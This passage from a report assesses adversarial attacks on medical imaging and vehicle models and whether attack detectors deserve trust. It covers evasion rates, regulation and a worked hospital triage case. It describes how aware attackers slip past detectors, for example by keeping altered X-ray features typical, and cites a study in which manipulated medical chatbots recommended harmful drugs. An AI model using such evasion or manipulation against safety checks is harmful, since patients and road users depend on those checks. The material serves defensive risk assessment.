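With an accuracy of 95% and attacks on 1% of inputs, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. In the hospital with 10 attacked scans among 100,000, it can lose only about 0.01 points, or 9.5 extra mistakes a year.

The result changes a great deal if attacks do more harm than ordinary mistakes. If a mistake caused by an attack does 100 times as much harm, the hospital can accept a loss of 0.94 points. Raff and colleagues note that the harm can differ by orders of magnitude, for instance when a fraudster moves a loan to a country that will not help recover it. However, robust training is expensive, and the formula leaves out that cost.

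The same reasoning gives a break-even point for an attack detector. In the earlier hospital example, a working detector caught 9.5 attacks a year and raised 1,000 false alarms. Even if the detector were free, it would be worthwhile only if a missed attack cost about 105 times as much as a false alarm. If an aware attacker cut the detection rate to 10%, a missed attack would have to cost about 1,000 times as much.

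Raff and colleagues also doubt that attackers often have enough access. They consider white-box attacks impractical against most companies, because someone with that much access could usually do harm more simply. They cite tests in which attacks with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks. Similarly, most attacks failed to transfer in the rooftop tests on commercial cars, and *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found black-box attacks less effective against real cloud services than research papers had suggested.

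Even so, Raff and colleagues rate evasion without full access as realistic. Their ratings also rest on their own judgement of how likely each attack is, since nobody has measured how often these attacks happen.

Attackers may also have easier options. Raff and colleagues point out that someone who could secretly alter a scan to change a cancer diagnosis could more easily alter the written medical record. This objection is good when the attacker has broken into the hospital's systems, but weaker when an insurer runs its own model on the scan, because changing the hospital's record would not change that model's output.

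Controls outside the model can also reduce the risk. Raff and colleagues suggest checking who can use a system, adding hand-written rules and retraining the model regularly, so that an attack built for an old version may stop working. They also recommend that experts check a random sample of the model's answers, which puts a probable upper limit on how common attacks are. If attacks are rare, the sample must be very large. A hospital that checked 1,000 scans and found no attack could conclude only that the rate was probably below 1 in 330. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, it would have to check about 30,000 scans.

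Having several layers of defence helps too. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook looks for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts and unusual behaviour before a classifier examines the content of a post. A spammer has to get past every layer, and usually cannot tell which one blocked an attempt.

To test their argument, Raff and colleagues reviewed eight cases that others had described as real-world or practical attacks, most of them from a public collection called MITRE ATLAS. None involved a medical system or a vehicle, and several were academic experiments. The clearest crime was a fraud against a Chinese government tax office that used facial recognition to validate invoices. The thieves obtained $77 million using stolen photographs and deepfakes that imitated a live person's responses. If the office required those responses to reject photographs, the thieves defeated something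 close to an attack detector. Raff and colleagues recommend fingerprints or in-person registration instead of a more robust model.

They expect the risk to grow because, as companies improve their ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest option left. They already recommend robust models for governments, banks and suppliers whose models other companies build on. They suggest that hospitals have mostly escaped such attacks because ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, brings criminals more money for less effort.

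### Why few recorded cases may not mean few attacks

An altered scan that fools both the task model and the detector produces a normal-looking result and no alarm. To discover the attack, someone would have to learn that the diagnosis was wrong, suspect manipulation rather than an ordinary mistake, and still have the original file. Incident records would therefore be empty if nobody attacked, but also if attacks succeeded and nobody noticed. In their 2023 slides, Apruzzese and colleagues wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" in response to whether real attackers compute gradients.

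Failed attacks should be easier to find than successful ones, because a detector would flag some of them. Their absence from the record is some evidence that attacks are rare, but only for organisations that run a detector and investigate its alarms, and there may be very few of those.

The dispute over gradients can also distract from simpler forms of evasion. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. It describes simple changes made without knowledge of the model as the most practical attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) adds that an attacker could try random changes and keep whichever works best. The attack on stereo cameras described earlier needed only a repeating pattern.

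Attackers can also buy or find the access they need. In one case that Raff and colleagues reviewed, a facial recognition company left its code and training data open to anyone through a badly configured web service. In another, outsiders worked out which harmless files an antivirus product was set to trust, and inserted text from them into malicious files. They could do this because anyone can buy the product. Anyone can also buy a car, so a manufacturer cannot count on keeping attackers away from the models in its cars. A hospital can protect a model it built itself, but a supplier may sell the same product to hundreds of hospitals.

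It is less clear how far AI has lowered the skill attackers need. According to Jia's study for the security company ReliaQuest, criminals mostly use AI to save time and effort on methods that already work, such as making convincing phishing pages. No published evidence from 2026 appears to show criminals using AI to get past an attack detector for medical images or vehicle sensors.

AI could still matter a good deal for such attacks, because the hardest part is often adapting a known method to a new detector. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate that work. AI systems can now write and test code on their own, so that may no longer be true.

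### Fraud as a motive in healthcare

*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2018) showed that attacks worked on models that perform medical tasks in three clinical fields. Finlayson and several co-authors, including legal scholars, then set out the policy problem in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (*Science*, 2019). Their main concern was fraud.

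Insurers and public programmes often pay for a procedure only if the patient meets set criteria. If an algorithm judges whether a scan meets those criteria, a provider who can change the algorithm's answer can get paid for an unnecessary procedure. *Rebirth of Distributed AI*, a review of research on digital health, repeats the argument and notes that insurers' reimbursement decisions are worth billions of dollars in the United States.

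*Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of attacks in eye care, summarises the technical side of the argument. Experts often disagree about borderline images, so it can be hard to show that an algorithm's answer was wrong. Medical images are highly standardised, so an attack on them does not have to survive changes in light and angle, as an attack on a road sign does. Many medical systems also share the same basic design, which makes it easier to transfer an attack from one to another. Text can also be a target. The *Science* article describes a hypothetical algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of opioid misuse from text, and suggests that carefully chosen synonyms could be enough to fool it.

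A clinic can commit this kind of fraud without a break-in, because it both takes the scan and sends it to the insurer. That weakens the objection that attackers lack access or could simply alter the record. But the clinic would not have the insurer's model, and could learn how it behaves only by submitting claims and waiting for the answers. A run of similar, suspicious claims could attract attention.

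When the *Science* article appeared, the Berkman Klein Center (2019), the Harvard research centre where two of the article's authors worked, wrote that adversarial examples had not yet had a significant impact in the real world. The fraud that researchers have documented is much simpler than altering a scan. *Fourteen years of manifestations and factors of health insurance fraud, 2006–2020* describes a nurse who billed an office visit for a patient who had only received a tetanus booster. In another case, a provider billed a routine consultation before a vasectomy as a highly complex examination, although the record did not even contain a blood pressure reading.

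Fraud that relies on false paperwork may become harder. *The Evolution of Automated Medical Billing With Artificial Intelligence* describes systems that compare bills with clinical records, and cites studies in which AI-based checks reduced fraudulent claims by up to 20% to 30%. If false paperwork becomes riskier, some fraudsters may start to alter the evidence behind it. That would fit Raff and colleagues' expectation that attacks on models will become more attractive as other methods become harder, but it is only a prediction so far.

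*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* mentions drug companies and healthcare providers as other possible attackers, since they might want a medical chatbot to favour their interests. The paper reports experiments rather than a real incident. In these experiments, for example, manipulated models recommended ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease.

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone using an adversarial example to obtain a medical payment or change a patient's diagnosis, or of anyone defeating an attack detector in a hospital.

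### Pranks, demonstrations, sabotage and theft in transport

Attackers on the road have more varied aims, and some could succeed just by triggering a detector whose alarm stops the vehicle.

| Kind of attack | Aim | Would a false alarm be enough? | Cases in the surveys and collections above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prank | A visible reaction from any passing vehicle | Yes, if the vehicle brakes or stops | None |
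| Research demonstration | Proof that a weakness exists | Only if the test is about false alarms | None on a vehicle among the eight cases, though many appear in research papers |
| Sabotage | A crash or disrupted traffic | For disruption, but less often for a crash | Two ambiguous reports of vehicle errors |
| Theft | A stationary vehicle, or its cargo | Yes, if the vehicle stops and stays there | None |

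Demonstrations show that an attack is possible, but they are poor evidence of how often criminals use it. Researchers choose attacks that are new and interesting, but a saboteur who wants cars to ignore a stop sign can use a crude method, such as removing the sign or covering it up, which also works on human drivers. An adversarial pattern has an advantage mainly if the attacker wants to affect automated vehicles without people noticing.

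Pranksters have less reason to stay hidden. They may also accept a low success rate, since a pattern that fools one passing car in 100 could still get a reaction within an hour on a busy road. That rate could be useless to a saboteur with a particular target, who needs the attack to work when that car passes.

No confirmed attack on a vehicle's attack detector appears in the public record either, but that record is thin. Apruzzese and colleagues used only two search phrases in 2022, which would miss a report that described an attack in other words. Raff and colleagues left out cases that lacked detailed references or relied only on human effort. Neither team examined the files of crash investigators or the internal incident reports of hospitals and carmakers.

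### The threats that detection research names

A detector's designers should at least say which attackers they have in mind, but much of the wider security literature is vague about this. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reviews defences based on generative adversarial networks, which train one network to produce convincing data and another to tell it from real data. The updated review covers 289 publications from January 2021 to June 2026. Of the 200 mainly about threat detection, 179 had a "general or unspecified" main threat.

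Nearly half of the 289 publications are about company networks, and few deal with vehicles. Most of the detectors look for intrusions or other abnormal activity rather than adversarial examples, so the figure does not apply to the detectors tested on scans and camera images.

The figure may also exaggerate the problem. Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues gave each publication one main category from a list that included evasion, tampering with training data, privacy leaks and a shortage of data. The list had no category for ordinary attacks such as flooding a network with traffic, so a paper about detecting those attacks could count as "general or unspecified". The researchers caution that their category definitions partly explain the strong link between a defence's purpose and its threat category. They also could not obtain 410 of the 718 reports they wanted to read in full.

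About 45% of the 289 publications were offline proofs of concept, and none showed that a defence had worked over a sustained period in real use. Only 18 treated evasion or other adversarial manipulation as the main threat.

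## How to assess the threat before relying on a detector

Hospitals and carmakers have no reliable attack rate to use because so few attacks have been recorded. They can still establish what an attack would do, who could carry it out, how often a competent attempt would succeed, and what would happen after an alarm. Laws and standards already call for most of this work, but no binding rule expressly requires a test by an attacker who knows about the detector, which is the part that matters most when assessing one.

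### What the rules require

In the EU, the main rule on attacks against AI systems is Article 15 of the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Providers must take measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples. An attack detector could be one such measure, but Article 15 does not specify a detection rate or what a tester should assume the attacker knows. It also requires providers to declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but not its accuracy under attack.

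These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A product already on sale by the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change, which may affect some publicly run hospitals.

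Article 15 may apply only partly to medical devices. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes a new power for the Commission to limit these duties where product law already gives equal or better protection, with a deadline of 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) describes a separate proposal to move medical devices to Section B of the Act's Annex I, which lists products to which Article 15 does not apply directly. But the July 2026 amendments moved only machinery there.

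Cars are already in Section B. The EU has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules, but a carmaker has no direct duty under Article 15.

The technical standards meant to add detail to Article 15 are late. Once the EU publishes them, regulators will presume that a provider who follows them complies, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). The standards need to address shortcomings that Nolte et al. found in the Act's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

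In the United States, section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires makers of certain medical devices to have processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity. It covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), non-binding guidance from the FDA, the US regulator of such devices, advises makers on how to do this. It recommends penetration tests, in which testers try to break into the product, but its chapter on testing does not mention adversarial examples or attackers who adapt to a detector.

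More specific advice is coming. A draft FDA guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices lists evasion as an example of the AI risks that cyber threats can affect, according to the security firm Blue Goat Cyber. An FDA agenda for 2026 still listed the final version as unfinished. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes AAMI CR515:2025, a voluntary document that sets out 15 types of threat to medical devices that use machine learning.

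UN Regulation 155 is the binding text for vehicles in the EU and Japan, but the United States does not apply it. To get a new vehicle type approved, a manufacturer must assess the risks of cyberattack, protect against them, and carry out "appropriate and sufficient" tests of the protection. ISO/SAE 21434, a voluntary standard for cybersecurity engineering, gives a method for this. ISO/PAS 8800, also voluntary, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, mainly errors and weak performance rather than deliberate attacks.

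Among the advisory texts, the NIST guide by Vassilev and colleagues comes closest to recommending a test with an aware attacker, since it recommends testing new defences against strong adaptive attacks. A regulator could also argue that a test with an unaware attacker is not "appropriate and sufficient" under UN Regulation 155, but the regulation does not state this explicitly.

| Step | Binding rules | Advice |
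|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the harm | AI Act (medical devices, from August 2028); UN Regulation 155 | FDA guidance; ISO/SAE 21434; ISO/PAS 8800 |
| 2. Identify attackers and their access | UN Regulation 155, in general terms | FDA guidance; ISO/SAE 21434; NIST guide |
| 3. Trace every route to the input | UN Regulation 155, in general terms | FDA guidance; ISO/SAE 21434 |
| 4. Test the whole pipeline with an aware attacker | None expressly | NIST guide, for new defences |
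| 5. Plan the response to an alarm | AI Act, on human oversight; UN Regulation 155, on responding to attacks | FDA guidance |
| 6. Judge the risk that remains | AI Act; UN Regulation 155 | FDA guidance; ISO/SAE 21434 |
| 7. Decide what triggers a re-test | AI Act, after substantial changes; section 524B and UN Regulation 155, through monitoring duties | FDA guidance, which suggests yearly tests as an example |

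### Harm, attackers and routes

A detector can prevent one kind of harm and cause another. If it takes a diagnostic tool out of service after an alarm, it may prevent a wrong diagnosis but delay care for everyone waiting. The FDA therefore recommends assessing safety and security separately, and checking that measures taken for one do not create new risks for the other. It also asks manufacturers to consider attacks that could harm many patients at once. If a supplier sells the same model and detector to hundreds of hospitals, an attack that works on one installation may work on them all.

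The sources differ on how to treat probability. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and Raff and colleagues multiply the probability of an attack by its cost. The FDA considers it impossible to estimate the likelihood of a cyber incident from past data, and instead recommends assessing how easily someone could exploit a weakness. ISO/SAE 21434 similarly rates an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment it requires.

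The FDA's approach of rating how easy an attack would be suits attack detectors better, because too few incidents have been recorded to estimate a probability. But ease of attack alone isn't enough to determine how much a hospital should spend on protection. The hospital can also calculate how many attacks a year would make the detector worth its false alarms. If the answer is thousands, it can decide against the detector without a precise estimate of the attack rate.

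The assessor should record what each possible attacker can alter, whether they receive any output, and whether they know the detector and its threshold as well as the task model. The attacker's goal determines what counts as success, and it may be less obvious than causing a wrong diagnosis. Yao and colleagues suggest that someone might attack a diagnostic system to damage a competing software vendor or undermine public trust in AI.

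The FDA recommends assuming that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, block or resend data on it. In a survey by Grosse and colleagues, only about a third of systems let outsiders submit inputs and see outputs. The survey measured the access that owners knowingly give, while the FDA's assumption concerns access that an intruder takes, so the two are compatible. An assessment needs to cover both, since an attacker could be an ordinary customer or an intruder.

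The assessor then traces the input from its origin to the decision and lists each point where someone could change it. The list should include the task model's answer on its way to the user, the detector's settings, and the channel for software updates. An attacker who can change the answer has no reason to alter the input image, and a detector that examines images would not detect the change.

### What an aware-attacker test has to measure

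The tester first sets the alarm threshold to give a false alarm rate that users will tolerate, then runs the attack through the product as installed, including the file format, resizing and any other processing. An attempt succeeds if it causes the harm defined at the start and no alarm prevents it. The joint success rate is the fraction of attempts that succeed.

A good test includes a worst-case attacker with full knowledge and one with the access judged realistic in the assessment. Testers should try several attacks on each input, because a real attacker can choose among them. If three attacks succeed on 40%, 35% and 30% of scans, the share that at least one of them defeats could be anything from 40% to 100%, depending on how much their successes overlap. Testers should also try to trigger alarms on inputs that the task model handles correctly.

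If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the true success rate of that attack is probably below 1%, but a better attack might succeed far more often. The result therefore depends heavily on who ran the test. For penetration tests, the FDA recommends reporting the testers' independence and expertise, the scope, duration and methods, and the findings. If an outside company did the work, the manufacturer should submit that company's original report. A buyer could ask for the same information about an aware-attacker test, because skill and effort made so much difference in the laboratory re-tests.

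### Why separate success rates must not be multiplied

Suppliers may report two figures, one for how often an attack fools the task model and another for how often the detector misses an attack. It is tempting to multiply them. The correct formula is

P(wrong answer and no alarm) = P(wrong answer) × P(no alarm | wrong answer)

The last term is the probability of no alarm among the inputs that fooled the task model. It can differ greatly from the share of all attacked inputs that raise no alarm. Suppose an attack fools the task model on 60% of inputs and evades the detector on 50%. Multiplying these rates gives 30%, but the true share of inputs that do both could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

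An aware attacker deliberately makes them overlap. If the two figures come from different attacks, even the range from 10% to 50% no longer holds.

The chest X-ray experiment by Yao and colleagues is an extreme case. When an attacker unaware of the detector used ordinary PGD, the Mahalanobis detector caught every attacked image at a 10% false alarm rate. With a miss rate of zero, this test implies that almost no attack gets through, however often the attack fools the diagnostic model. When the attacker also kept the image's features typical, 90.9% of attacks fooled the diagnostic model and the detector flagged none of those at the same false alarm rate, so the joint success rate was 90.9%.

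In that last calculation, multiplying 90.9% by a miss rate of 100% is correct, because Yao and colleagues measured detection on the images that had fooled the model. With about 320 test images, the true joint rate probably lies between 87% and 94%.

Mixing figures from different tests can also make an attack look stronger than it is. In the test with a substitute model, ordinary attacks fooled the diagnostic model on 83.2% of eye photographs, but the Mahalanobis detector separated the altered photographs perfectly from clean ones. Attacks designed to avoid detection did much better against the detector but fooled the model on only 68.2%. An assessor who combined the higher success rate with the better stealth would overstate the threat, because no attack in the test achieved both.

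### A full assessment of a radiology triage tool

Suppose a hospital uses a triage tool to sort chest X-rays by urgency. It takes 100,000 of these scans a year, of which 1,000 show a collapsed lung. The tool finds 900 of these and wrongly marks another 2,100 scans as urgent, so about eight scans a day go to the top of the list. Radiologists read urgent scans within half an hour and all others within 24 hours. The supplier offers an attack detector with a reported detection rate of 100% at a 10% false alarm rate.

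The main harm is delay. If an altered scan makes the tool miss a collapsed lung, the patient may wait a day instead of half an hour, which could be fatal. A radiologist will still read the scan, so the attack does not by itself cause a permanently wrong diagnosis. The other harm comes from false alarms, which lengthen the urgent list and make real emergencies wait.

The hospital identifies three possible attackers: an extortionist who has broken into the network, an employee with access to the image archive, and someone who wants to discredit the hospital or the supplier. Insurance fraud is not a plausible motive because no payment depends on the tool's output. The supplier sells the same product elsewhere, so the hospital assumes that a determined attacker could study a copy.

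The X-ray goes from the scanner to the archive and then to the tool, which sends its answer to the radiologists' work list. Some scans come from other hospitals. An intruder could alter an image at any of these points, but could more easily change the tool's answer from "urgent" to "routine" on its way to the list. The detector cannot protect against that, so the hospital should secure this link whether or not it buys the detector.

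The supplier's 100% figure comes from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. The hospital therefore asks an independent team to test the installed system against an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to evade it. If the joint success rate matches the 90.9% in the X-ray experiment, about nine in ten attempts on scans that show a collapsed lung would leave the patient waiting and raise no alarm.

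The detector would catch all ten if the attacker were unaware of it. In either case, it would also flag about 10,000 clean scans a year, or 27 a day. If each alarm moved a scan to the top of the list, the number of scans there would grow from eight a day to 35, and more than three quarters of them would be false alarms. Even with ten unaware attackers every year, the hospital would handle about 1,000 false alarms for each attack it caught.

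Lowering the false alarm rate to 1% would cut the extra load to fewer than three scans a day. But the supplier doesn't report a detection rate at that threshold, so the team would have to measure it, again with an attacker who knows about the detector.

Human review also has weaknesses. Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded more than 2.5 million alarms from bedside monitors in five intensive care units over 31 days. They checked 12,671 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and found that 89% were false. The study shows that hospitals already have far more alarms than they can investigate thoroughly, though it did not measure how often staff ignored a real one.

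A radiologist may also trust the tool too much. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Even very experienced radiologists rated only 46% correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82% when it was right. A radiologist who reviews an alarm should therefore see the scan without the tool's answer. The FDA also says that when a manufacturer passes a risk on to users, those users need the relevant information and the ability to act on it.

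The hospital has an easier check, because a radiologist eventually reads every scan. In a normal year, the tool misses 100 collapsed lungs that radiologists later find. Nine successful attacks would raise this to 109, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. But the hospital could review all 109 cases, about two a week, and compare each archived image with a digital fingerprint that the scanner recorded when it took the picture. A mismatch would show that the image had been altered.

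This check would come too late for the first patient, and it would fail if the attacker also controlled the scanner or the fingerprints. It could still expose a series of attacks, and it involves about 1% as many cases as the detector's false alarms do. To limit the harm to the first patient, the hospital could require a radiologist to read every X-ray from the emergency department within, say, four hours, whatever the tool's answer is.

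After these measures, an aware attacker could still delay a diagnosis by up to four hours in the emergency department and by up to a day elsewhere. The hospital might accept this risk, since the same delays would occur without any triage tool. On this evidence, it should not count the detector as protection against an aware attacker, and the low alarm threshold would do more harm than good. It could run the detector in the background at a stricter threshold to help decide which scans to audit.

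Several events should trigger a new test:

- The supplier updates the model or the detector, or the hospital changes the threshold, adds exclusions or replaces a scanner.
- Someone publishes an attack on a similar detector, or leaks the product's code or parameters.
- The hospital gives the tool more responsibility, for example by letting it clear normal scans without a radiologist.

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, defined as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. Giving the tool more responsibility would probably qualify. A newly published attack would not, because the product stays the same, but it would fall under the duty to monitor for vulnerabilities. An assessment updated only when the product's version changes can therefore go out of date unnoticed. The FDA expects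 weaknesses to become easier to exploit over a device's life, so a hospital should not put off fixing one that only a skilled tester could exploit today.

### A vehicle has to keep driving

The triage tool can set a suspicious scan aside, but a car keeps moving after it rejects a camera image. At 50 km/h it travels 14 metres in the next second, so rejecting the image is also a driving decision. Anyone at the roadside could attack the car, and someone who owns the same model of car can practise on it in private. Possible routes of attack include the scene itself, light or laser beams aimed at a sensor, the vehicle's internal network, map data and software updates.

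The harm can again take two forms. A car may miss a stop sign, or a false alarm may make it brake unnecessarily. How serious the false alarm is depends on what the car does next.

| Response | What it depends on | Cost of a false alarm | What someone gains by provoking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A radiologist reads the scan | Time, and a reading without the tool's answer | A few minutes | Overworked staff who stop trusting alarms |
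| The driver takes over | An alert driver with enough time | An interruption and some loss of trust | A distracted driver at a bad moment |
| The car consults a second sensor | A sensor that measures the same thing and that the attacker has not reached | Very little | Little, unless the sensors then disagree |
| The car slows down | Following traffic that can react | A delay and some risk of a rear collision | Slower traffic |
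| The car makes a safe stop | A safe place to stop | A blocked road or stranded passengers | A stationary vehicle |

Human review works less well in a car than in a hospital, and a driverless taxi has no driver to consult. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, the driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres in that time. A driver can take over calmly at the end of a motorway, but not when a stop sign 30 metres ahead has just disappeared from the camera's view.

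Checking a second sensor is the least disruptive response when the alarm is false, because it takes a fraction of a second and passengers never notice. But the sensor has to measure something relevant. Lidar can confirm a solid obstacle ahead, but it cannot normally read a speed limit. A digital map can supply the usual limit, though perhaps not a temporary one at roadworks. In the earlier test, comparing camera and lidar data gave a false alarm rate of 26%, so disagreement between sensors alone cannot justify an emergency stop.

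Slowing down is often the best first response when the sensors disagree. Going from 50 to 30 km/h reduces the energy of a crash to 36% of its value at 50 km/h and lets the cameras take about 1.7 times as many pictures per metre of road. Slowing down also limits what a prankster can achieve. But a car that misses a stop sign and enters a junction at 30 km/h can still kill someone.

Stopping removes the danger from the car's own speed but can create others. Braking moderately from 50 km/h, at 4 metres per second squared, takes about 24 metres, and the car may come to rest on a railway crossing or in a tunnel. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. The incident involved no attack, but it shows that a manoeuvre meant to improve safety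 can injure someone if the car's assessment of the situation is wrong.

People have already made driverless vehicles stop without any knowledge of machine learning. In July 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. In the research tests described earlier, half a second of a repeating pattern could trigger emergency braking, and small shifts in shared data caused needless braking in 9 of 12 simulated runs. A detector whose only response is to stop the vehicle would give attackers another way to force a stop.

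Ordinary false alarms add up across a fleet. If a detector raises one false alarm in 1,000 hours and 100,000 cars each drive for an hour a day, the fleet will have about 100 false alarms a day. If each alarm only slows the car briefly, few people may notice, but 100 cars stopping without reason every day would be dangerous and would soon lead to a recall.

A carmaker could therefore make the response stronger as the evidence grows. The car would first consult another sensor, then slow down if the conflict persisted, and stop only if it could no longer drive safely and had found a suitable place. These steps take time, and an attacker can exploit the delay by starting the attack close to a junction. For this reason, the aware-attacker test should run on a moving vehicle or in a closed-loop simulation, and should count crashes, missed signs and provoked stops rather than flagged frames.

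### Protecting the path or adding a detector

Many attacks on scans and vehicle messages need access to the path between the source and the model. Authentication protects that path. A scanner can attach a digital signature, a code computed from the image and a secret key. The triage tool checks the code, and any change to the image, even to one pixel, makes the check fail. An attacker without the key can't get an altered image past this check by making it look normal.

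Raff and colleagues recommend such signatures for training data, to stop anyone from altering images or labels after collection. They note that an attacker would then have to interfere before the signing or join the team that labels the data. Likewise, a signature on a scan cannot expose an alteration made inside the scanner, and it gives no protection if the attacker steals the key.

Signature checking can also fail on legitimate files. Compressing an X-ray or converting it to another format changes the data, so the hospital has to check the signature beforehand or have a trusted system sign the new version. Older scanners may not support signatures, and scans from other hospitals may arrive without them.

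A detector could be useful for those unsigned scans. If 5% of the hospital's 100,000 X-rays a year came from outside, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate would flag about 50 clean ones a year, instead of about 1,000 if it checked every X-ray. It would still need to pass a test against attackers who know about it. An attacker would also know to send altered scans from outside, so the hospital might have a radiologist read outside scans first instead.

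For messages inside a vehicle, authentication is again the stronger starting point. One common scheme adds a 24-bit code to each message, so a random forgery has about a 1 in 17 million chance of being accepted. No intrusion detector described so far comes close to that. On the older CAN network, however, the code and a counter that prevents replays can take up four of a message's eight data bytes. UN Regulation 155 lists checking the authenticity and integrity of messages as a countermeasure, and manufacturers must adopt the listed countermeasures relevant to their risks or find another that works.

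Authentication does not stop attacks that happen before the data is signed. A camera can accurately record a stop sign with a sticker on it, and the signed image will pass authentication. A legitimate vehicle can also sign and share false sensor data. To defend against these attacks, a carmaker needs a better task model, independent sensors or a detector.

A buyer should therefore secure the input path first, then consider a detector for the routes that are still open. For the triage tool, these are mainly scans from outside and a compromised scanner, while a car is still exposed to anything its sensors pick up on the road.

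### When reliance is justified

A hospital or carmaker can justify relying on a detector if an independent, competent team that knows how the detector works has attacked the installed pipeline and rarely managed to both fool the main system and evade the detector. Such successes must be rare enough that the remaining harm would be acceptable even if an attacker did appear. Users must also be able to handle the false alarms, and an attacker who provokes alarms on purpose must not be able to cause serious harm. Someone must be responsible for repeating the test when the product, its use or the known attacks change.

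More limited reliance makes sense if the detector has been tested only against attackers who don't know about it, or if its designers ran the only test against attackers who do. The detector can still help choose scans for an audit, prompt a check with a second sensor, or stop careless attackers, but nobody should remove another safeguard because of it. Limited reliance does little harm if a detector that never raised another alarm would leave patients and passengers no worse off than before it was installed.

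Relying on a detector is unjustified if the supplier's only evidence is a test with attackers unaware of the detector, or a figure obtained by multiplying the separate success rates for fooling the model and evading the detector. It is also unjustified if attackers still have an easier way to cause the same harm, or if the absence of an alarm is used to justify taking a greater risk. The fact that a detector found nothing suspicious is not a good reason for a hospital to let a triage tool clear X-rays without a radiologist, or for a carmaker to let drivers look away from the road.
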